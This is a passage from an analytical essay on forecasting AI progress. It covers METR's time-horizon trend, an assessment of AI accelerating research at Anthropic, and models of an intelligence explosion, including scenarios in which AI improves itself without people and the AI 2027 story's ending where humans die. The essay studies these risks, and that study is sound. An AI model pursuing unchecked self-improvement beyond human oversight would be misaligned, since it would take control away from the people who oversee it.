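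Among the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K at about 0.02 + 0.76r. If METR's trend follows the same pattern, doubling every four months means that r is 2.08 and K would be about 1.6. With three years of data and a forecast three years ahead, the standard deviation is 3.9 on the logarithmic scale. Dividing by 2.08 converts this to nearly two years either way. METR's trend has been steadier than this so far, but it is also more than twice as fast as any in their data, and it tracks time horizons, while they studied prices.

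### Which horizon would be enough?

The weakest step is the choice of H. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) objected that people were treating METR's study as a prediction of general AI within five years, though little in it concerned general AI. The AI Futures Project, which has relied on the trend more than most, concedes much of the point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

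In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The revision may well have been sensible, but he didn't derive it from the trend.

One reply is that, with exponential growth, mistakes about H have little effect on the predicted date. At four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's revision brings the date forward by only about six months, and even a tenfold mistake shifts it by little more than a year. The same arithmetic weakens Naam's objection, because if AI's horizon on real work is a hundred times shorter than on METR's tasks, it is less than seven doublings behind, or a little over two years.

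This reply works only if the horizon on real work is growing as fast as the one METR measures, and Naam argues that the gap between them is widening. It also fails if research depends on something that task length doesn't measure. A researcher must choose problems and recognize which results matter, and designing tests for METR, which AI failed to do, is an example of such work. METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, with horizons starting from very different levels. But if judgment improves much more slowly than coding, the coding trend gives a date for an Automated Coder and only the earliest possible date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

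As a second reply, Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers, and all three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. The speedup has the advantage that its required level is less uncertain. The agreement is some evidence against a badly wrong choice of horizon, which would probably have made one date differ from the others. However, all three quantities depend on the same models and the same investment. If progress slows, all three forecasts are likely to be too early, much as forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws tend to err in the same direction.

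### Chislenko's objection

Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher, raised a more general objection in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organized. People once plotted population, which seemed to be heading for infinity until its growth slowed. They then plotted energy use, which also slowed, and later looked to expansion into space. By 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought this was natural, because the quantity about to peak is also the one growing most impressively, which makes all of history look like preparation for it. To illustrate this kind of extrapolation, he recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

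If Chislenko was right, a trend's fame is a reason to distrust it, and METR's chart is famous. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying it with equal intensity.

Computing power, the quantity that Chislenko named in 1998, nevertheless kept growing exponentially for decades. A single technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, with slow early progress, then rapid growth, then a leveling off. But *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as many such curves on top of one another, with new techniques taking over as old ones reach their limits. A trend can therefore outlast every method that contributes to it. Nobody could have described each new technique in detail beforehand, yet the overall growth in computing power was fairly predictable, which is some evidence against Popper's pessimism about forecasting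 knowledge.

Moore's law began with a doubling every year and later slowed to one every two years. Over twenty years, the first rate gives a millionfold increase and the second about a thousandfold. Someone who correctly predicted that exponential growth would continue could still have been wrong by decades about when it would reach a given level.

Chislenko's examples are also selective, since he mentioned only trends that had faded. Nagy and colleagues collected whatever data they could find, whether or not the trends were famous, and most of them continued well enough to be useful. Their sample doesn't fully rebut his argument, because it contains few technologies that people abandoned early, but it suggests that exponential growth is common in technology and not in itself a sign that growth will soon stop.

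AI tests have gone through something like Chislenko's sequence, with models reaching the top of one benchmark after another and researchers moving on to harder ones. But population curves flattened because populations grew more slowly, while AI scores flattened because the models had answered nearly every question correctly. METR replaced its first set of tasks in 2026 for the same reason, so the replacement is not evidence of a slowdown.

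Chislenko's better point was that extending a curve without knowing what drives it is only a mental exercise. He thought that without better designs, a million times more computing power would just turn a simulated insect into a great many very fast insects. The known drivers of the AI trend are money, computing power, human researchers and, increasingly, AI itself. The first three can't keep growing at their recent rates indefinitely, so a forecaster who extends the trend far beyond 2030 is relying more and more on AI to sustain it.

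## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

How long AI can sustain its own progress depends partly on how much it already contributes, and only the companies that build AI have the records to measure that. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed some of these records. Anthropic's records suggest that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. OpenAI's and Google's records suggest that AI is reliable only on research tasks that take a person a few minutes.

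### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. A METR team worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcounts, staff surveys, the computing power used for training, and the amount Anthropic spent on running AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

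The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A point on the index means little by itself, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that holds, the time horizon doubles in half the time when the index climbs twice as fast.

METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. That interval covers only one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

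The last column below shows how many years of progress at the old pace would happen in 2027–2030 if the new pace held steady.

| Estimate | New pace relative to old | Old-pace years in 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 7.6 (6.0–11.2) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 4.4–11.6 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3–3) | about 8 (5.2–12) |

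These differences change forecast dates. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is six years away at the old pace, it would arrive early in 2030 at 1.9 times that pace and in 2031 at 1.4 times.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam prefers something like the first, since much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors. A company can catch up quickly by doing what others have shown to be possible, but it can't keep gaining that way once it leads.

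The estimate also relies on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The newest internal models make that harder to argue, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But few new models appear each year, and a jump followed by ordinary growth can look much like faster growth until several more have come out.

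Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, lists the one-time jump among several skeptical interpretations. Others are that Anthropic's models have improved more on the metrics than in the underlying abilities, that the company moved training compute into reinforcement learning, and that the benchmarks are saturating. METR also acknowledges the saturation problem. When a model already gets nearly everything right, a few more correct answers can change its estimated ability a lot, so the index becomes noisier in the range where the acceleration is supposed to appear.

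### How METR inferred the cause

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. If that is right, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's rate of model improvement, which is now 1.9 times the old rate. Without AI, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

The public part of METR's argument mostly eliminates other explanations. Faster growth in training compute would have made Anthropic's models improve faster without any help from AI, but METR looked at the training records and was confident that compute growth had not sped up. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. The interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling due to AI. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right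 now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These answers came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, and there are good reasons to distrust them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR has since found signs that newer models speed programmers up. But in May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

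Counts of finished work have a different weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. In an extreme case, if researchers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and neither was any use without the other, they could only double their output even if coding took no time. Companies may also write more code of lower value once coding takes less effort.

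Even a true twelvefold gain in productivity would not make progress twelve times faster. Cotra worked backward from a doubling of overall progress to the gain in labor it would require:

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better software, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute. If each used to supply half the growth and only software speeds up, software progress must triple for the total to double (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
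2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much as people could do without AI.

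Cotra finds it striking that ten is so close to the twelve staff reported. The agreement only weakly supports METR's conclusion, because other plausible assumptions would give a very different answer and the twelve comes from an informal poll. The calculation is more useful as a warning against treating productivity figures as rates of progress. It implies that a company could make its researchers ten times faster and only double the speed at which its models improve.

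### Spending as a rival explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano concluded that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam, who reports their analysis, adds that it doesn't settle how much of the gain came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, describes a similar objection from skeptics, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its capabilities. This objection works only if the growth in spending has sped up, because spending that grows at a constant rate can't explain an acceleration.

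METR's finding about training compute does not refute it. A company also pays for compute for experiments, data, staff and running AI agents. Spending on any of these could have grown faster while training compute kept to its old trend.

The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude on its research, an economist can count the cost as an input and METR can count the work as AI's contribution, and both are correct. Predicting what happens next requires knowing whether each dollar will buy more research over time. If the amount stays roughly constant, the acceleration will end when spending stops growing so fast. If better models increase it, progress could stay fast on a flat budget.

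### Bottlenecks and autonomous work

A shortage of something AI cannot supply could still slow progress. According to passages quoted by thezvi, METR found no evidence that limits on data, algorithmic progress, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress within 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A tentative finding about one year gives only weak support to forecasts that need the acceleration to last until 2030.

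Most of the speedup came from AI assisting researchers rather than replacing them. METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic does not have what the report calls a Superhuman AI Researcher, or anything close enough to one for METR to detect. This speedup is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than the same speedup from AI working alone would be, because people still have to choose, direct and check the work.

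### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

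In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that disclosing what drives the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other companies how to go faster. This fear is reasonable, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when he expressed it.

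METR's assessment is something like expert testimony, and it deserves real weight. METR is funded by donations and, as thezvi points out, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence changed their minds. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreement within the team. METR also has an incentive to be gentle, since it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions. A forecast that relies on the assessment should use the whole range from 1.3 to 3, not just the headline figure of two.

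### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation of the research is plausibly the cause.

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thought the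 models might already have crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to its S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it might imminently meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company had not identified any current model as having exceeded it. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic stated that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

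So the announcement is partly a forecast. The policy sensibly allows this, because a company that waits for proof may act too late. But the announcement relies on much of the same internal data as METR's measurement, so citing it as a second measurement counts that data twice and adds a prediction.

### OpenAI's and Google's task records

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has disclosed how often its agents succeed at real research tasks of different lengths. It published monthly figures in September 2026 and extended them in November with a revised method. Google DeepMind included a similar chart, for one period only, in its Gemini Argon release.

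Naam used these records to find the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, which was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, the length for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours.

Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to 16 minutes because researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, and sometimes the agent's tools break. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent that succeeds at 72% of all tasks succeeds at 80% of the possible ones. Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a correction of this size can roughly double the 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect researcher would never reach 80%. A horizon at such a high success rate is therefore very sensitive to guesses about how many tasks were impossible.

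OpenAI reports 46% success on tasks lasting two to four hours, which sounds better than Naam's figure of 16 minutes. If METR's curve passes through both figures, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. OpenAI and Naam are thus describing much the same performance, and "two hours" and "16 minutes" differ mainly in the success rate required. OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports.

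### What a lower starting point does to the date

Four hours is 15 times 16 minutes, and

log₂(240/16) = 3.9

so a forecaster who starts from Naam's figure needs about four more doublings. That adds 16 months to the forecast at four months per doubling, and 27 months at seven. The lower figure is also more recent. If it describes October 2026, the last month in Naam's comparison, an 80% horizon of one working year is 12.9 doublings away and arrives early in 2031 at the faster rate or in 2034 at the slower one, instead of early 2029 or 2031.

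This delay is probably too long, because METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that someone who already knows the project may be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths are closer to an insider's time, a task that takes one year on METR's scale might take as little as a tenth of a year on OpenAI's. The required horizon then has to be shortened along with the starting point, which leaves only 9.6 doublings and gives a date of late 2029 or 2032.

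This correction explains only part of Naam's larger gaps. He used the models' scores on the Epoch index to estimate their time horizons on METR's scale, and the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Even if the timing differed tenfold, a factor of three or four would remain, presumably because real work is messy.

Naam's evidence that the gap is widening comes from OpenAI, where the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the slower doubling will matter more than the lower starting point. But five months is a short period, and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, people give them harder problems that would take a human the same time, so the measured success rate can stay flat even though the agents are better.

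### How both sets of figures can be right

METR measured how fast models improve, and Naam measured how long a task AI can finish reliably. A company can gain a lot from AI that often fails. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. The researcher lets the agent try, spends 15 minutes checking, and does the task herself if it failed. On average this takes her

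15 + 0.54 × 180 = 112 minutes

instead of 180, so she works 1.6 times as fast with an assistant that fails more often than it succeeds. If checking took 90 minutes, she would be slightly slower than if she had never asked.

That is still far from the tenfold gain in Cotra's calculation. To reach it, Anthropic's researchers would have to run many agents at once, have much better agents than OpenAI's, or use them for work that nobody would otherwise have done. These are all possible because the figures come from different companies and Anthropic's newest models are unreleased. But if Anthropic's AI performs about as well as OpenAI's, it is harder to see how it could account for 80% of a doubling, and spending becomes a more plausible explanation.

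The two sides may also be measuring different kinds of ability. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separates narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that are valuable across the economy, and allows narrow capabilities to improve without broad ones. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the acceleration extends beyond them. Fast progress on tasks with a clear test and slow progress on everything else would produce roughly the figures that both sides report.

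Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its agents' success rates on real tasks by task length and month, as OpenAI has. All three companies could go further by running every new model on a fixed set of past research tasks. This would show whether the slow growth at OpenAI comes from the AI or from harder assignments. They would also have to report how often human colleagues succeed at the same tasks and how long it takes to check the work.

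Identifying the cause of the acceleration requires different data. Wu lists quantities that companies could measure and feasibly share. The most useful comparison would be between the growth of algorithmic progress and the growth of experiment compute, staff and spending on agents. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed while those inputs grew at their old rates, spending could not be the explanation. If all of them sped up together, Imas and Garicano would have the better case.

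An experiment would be even more convincing. METR's trials compared programmers working with and without AI, but METR found that this comparison is no longer reliable, partly because many programmers are unwilling to work without AI. A company could instead randomly assign projects to its newest model or to one from a year ago, then count how many in each group produce improvements that end up in the next model. It could publish the ratio of the two counts without revealing the improvements themselves. This would answer most of McCandlish's objection, though rivals would still learn how much better the newest model is at research.

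## Models of an intelligence explosion and their changing dates

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, but that speed may not keep rising. Better AI makes research faster, but every discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find. Economists have a simple model for weighing these two effects. The AI Futures Project has built a much more detailed model that also gives dates, and its authors' dates have moved by years in both directions since April 2025.

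### The simplest model

Let S be the capability of AI and R the amount of research effort that goes into improving it. Suppose that

growth rate of S = S^(−β) × R^λ

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and AI becomes four times as capable, the same researchers improve it half as fast in percentage terms. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

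While humans do all the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire, and if they stop hiring, progress slows. Now suppose that AI takes over the research completely, and that AI twice as capable supplies twice as much effort. Then R = S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as AI improves, which is an intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though machines do all the work. I. J. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion once machines could design better machines. Wu and eight coauthors point out that this doesn't follow if returns diminish quickly enough.

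Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When λ − β is 0.2, that factor is 0.87. When λ − β is −0.2, it is 1.15. If the first doubling takes a year, these are the total times:

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | the same | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
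| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 6.7 years | 20 years | 101 years |

In the top row, S becomes infinite after 7.7 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit missing from the equation would have to slow the growth before then. But twenty doublings are already a millionfold increase. The three rows are less than three years apart after five doublings and more than ninety years apart after twenty. Someone with noisy measurements of the early doublings could easily be unable to tell which row applied.

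### Estimates of the returns

We can estimate the balance between λ and β from past progress. If S has been growing at a steady rate, extra effort must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty. In that case

λ/β = (growth rate of S) / (growth rate of R)

This ratio is the return on research, roughly the number of times capability doubles when research effort doubles. An explosion requires a return above 1.

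Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argued for replacing the single number in the simple equation with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. The simple equation treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If capability is too low, progress is limited by the tasks that only humans can do, and if efficiency is too low, a company with a fixed stock of chips has fewer for each task as AI takes on more of them. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

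Tadepalli used recent trends to estimate a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges.

The interval for efficiency includes both slowing and accelerating growth. If efficiency is the tighter constraint, a return of 1.07 means that growth gets about 5% faster each time the total stock of past research doubles, after allowing for duplicated work. At 0.45, growth gets about 32% slower, and at 2.52 the growth rate nearly triples. The largest unknown is how fast efficiency has been improving, because existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty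 considerably by publishing better data.

Wu reached a less favorable estimate using a different method. The feedback sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Wu and coauthors estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point since coding agents came into use, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over five points, that compounds to a 54% gain, whereas productivity would have to double for the feedback to sustain itself.

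They also found signs that the gain per point is increasing. Anthropic's staff later reported that their productivity had doubled within a few months. If the index rises by 15 points a year, doubling every four months means a gain of almost exactly 15% per point. But the gain per point is smaller if Anthropic's models are improving faster than that, and the reports came from informal polls. So the feedback may be close to the threshold, but nobody has good enough data to tell whether it is above or below.

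The 49% refers to Tadepalli's condition, which concerns whether growth would eventually keep accelerating with no new chips or researchers. It doesn't measure the probability of an explosion within any particular period. An explosion could still be decades away if the condition holds, and AI companies could still make very rapid progress for several years by buying more chips if it fails.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

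Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips for experiments, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose labor and experiment compute start out equally important, and a company multiplies its research labor by 100 without buying any chips. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 0.5, research output only doubles, and no amount of additional labor would raise it noticeably. Output rises tenfold if the elasticity is 1 and about thirtyfold if it is 2.

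*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main analysis, the two were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion. But if new ideas have to be tested on models as large as the best existing ones, compute could remain a bottleneck however many AI researchers there are. Compute matters much less if small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. The data also come from a period when humans did nearly all the research, and Whitfill and Wu had only rough measures of research compute and wages.

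A company that can't get more chips can still learn more from each experiment by choosing its experiments better. Researchers call this skill "research taste", and it includes picking a direction and learning the right lesson from a result. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion therefore depend heavily on how quickly AI acquires taste, which is much harder to measure than coding ability.

### Hanson's and More's objections

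Robin Hanson had already made the central objection in the 1998 discussion he organized. He asked readers to imagine an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. If that task stays equally hard, each step takes less time than the last, and intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. But people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet they gain less from schooling after a while because teachers begin with the most valuable ideas. Computers made chip engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law because, as Hanson put it, "their design tasks got harder."

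In the simple model, Hanson's imaginary engineer has a β of zero, so any positive λ produces an explosion. Hanson was right that this is unrealistic. Wu cites evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at the same rate. AI research has used up easy gains too. Tadepalli gives the example of deleting duplicated text from training data, which a developer can do only once.

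However, a positive β doesn't rule out an explosion, because λ could still be larger. Hanson's examples also differ from automated research. Faster computers helped chip engineers but didn't replace them, so research effort grew much more slowly than the power of the chips. If AI did all the research, effort would grow along with capability. The estimates of returns are meant to measure whether that growth would outpace the increasing difficulty.

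In the same discussion, the philosopher Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but did not expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and cognitive scientists haven't managed to raise it. An AI might think faster than one person, but a community of people can divide up the work. Fast thinkers would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought the improvement might take years, decades or even centuries.

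More's comparison with cognitive scientists is weak. They can't rewrite a brain or copy the best one a thousand times, whereas AI developers can change nearly everything about a model and have made enormous improvements within a few years. He also granted that millions of fast AIs working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", and an AI company with one Superhuman AI Researcher could run many copies of it at once. His point about waiting for experiments is much stronger and has since become the argument about computing power.

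More also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks, because it would need money, cooperation and physical equipment, and would often have to work at the pace of slower organizations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". These constraints are a good reason to doubt the most sudden scenarios, but a surge that packed decades of technological progress into a few years would still be a Singularity by most definitions.

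### *AI 2027* and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. The story has two endings, one in which humans keep control and one in which they die. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks.

The same researchers also published a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They defined this as AI that matches a company's best programmer, with thirty copies in place of each programmer on staff, all working thirty times as fast. This is a harder milestone to reach than an Automated Coder.

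In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized this simulation in detail. The most serious problem was a curve that carried about 40% of the probability. On this curve, AI's time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time. The horizon therefore became infinite after 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, whatever its starting value. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The simulation used a fixed 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty, although the dates depended heavily on that figure.

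titotal also showed that another curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fits the data just as well. One gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. And a graph that the authors had promoted as their prediction did not come from the simulation at all. titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model.

Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, conceded several mistakes, including the graph, and awarded titotal a $500 bounty for finding them. But he thought superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. He wrote that without the disputed curve, the probability would fall but stay above 10%. He defended using judgment where data were lacking, and called the model the least bad one available. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change his overall median, then added a correction that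 it plausibly would.

I think titotal's criticism of the curve succeeds, because a forecast that hardly depends on how good AI is today can't be based much on AI's progress. But a bad argument for 2027 is not evidence for a later date. titotal was also confident that AI could not set off an intelligence explosion by improving its software alone. Tadepalli's estimates make that claim look too strong.

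### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the simulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows AI research through three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend, then adjusts it for slower growth in chips and staff, for help from AI itself, and for the possibility that doublings get easier. The stage ends with an Automated Coder.
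2. AI automates research taste. Once coding is automated, experiment compute becomes the main constraint, so progress depends increasingly on choosing experiments well. The stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. AI improves itself without people. The result may be a Top-Expert-Dominating AI and a superintelligence within months, or the explosion may fizzle out until companies have more chips.

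Data support only some of the inputs, and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses. For the third stage, they tested whether improvements in taste alone could keep speeding up progress. With Lifland's median inputs, these improvements were not enough, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last, but doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Growth in computing power could still make the whole process fast. Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and his personal forecast raised this to 30%.

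With his inputs, the new model put a superhuman coder about five years later than the old one, mostly because of corrections to the model rather than news about AI. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to a smaller speedup from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had a bug that exaggerated this speedup, and it inadvertently assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, an assumption Hanson had criticized in 1998. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for experiment compute, and revised inputs accounted for about a year each.

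### The dates

These are the authors' personal medians, which include their own adjustments to the model:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
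| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025, the model's estimated date for an Automated Coder, using Lifland's inputs, was late 2030. To get his own forecast, Lifland added more than a year to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and possible shortages of data.

News reports often mixed these figures up. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the December update as a delay from 2027 to the 2030s for autonomous coding, with superintelligence in 2034. But 2027 was the date in the story, and Kokotajlo and Lifland already had later medians when they published it. Their own dates moved about two years later, for an easier milestone than the original one.

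By April 2026 the predicted dates were getting earlier again. Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected the time horizon to double every 5.5 months, but after seeing new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Coding agents were also selling extremely well.

In August they added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them u times as fast, Lifland and colleagues assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a u of 20. The wait is then

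5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months

or until May 2028. If u was really 1.2, near the top of the range METR found in a trial, the wait is 33 months, until May 2029. The full model gives Kokotajlo an earlier date because it includes AI speeding up its own development.

The three authors used the same model but disagreed widely. In August, Kokotajlo was 90% confident of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% confident of one by October 2070. When a reader pointed out that their forecasts weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

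### A failed test

The model also made a prediction that METR's work at Anthropic could test within months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's estimate that progress had nearly doubled in speed with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. This gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7

so AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given under 4% to a speedup that large by November.

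A 4% event does happen one time in 25, but it is much more likely if the model is wrong. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the model in August, and thought a faster alternative would have given the same result a 40% chance. After seeing the result, her confidence in the model should fall to

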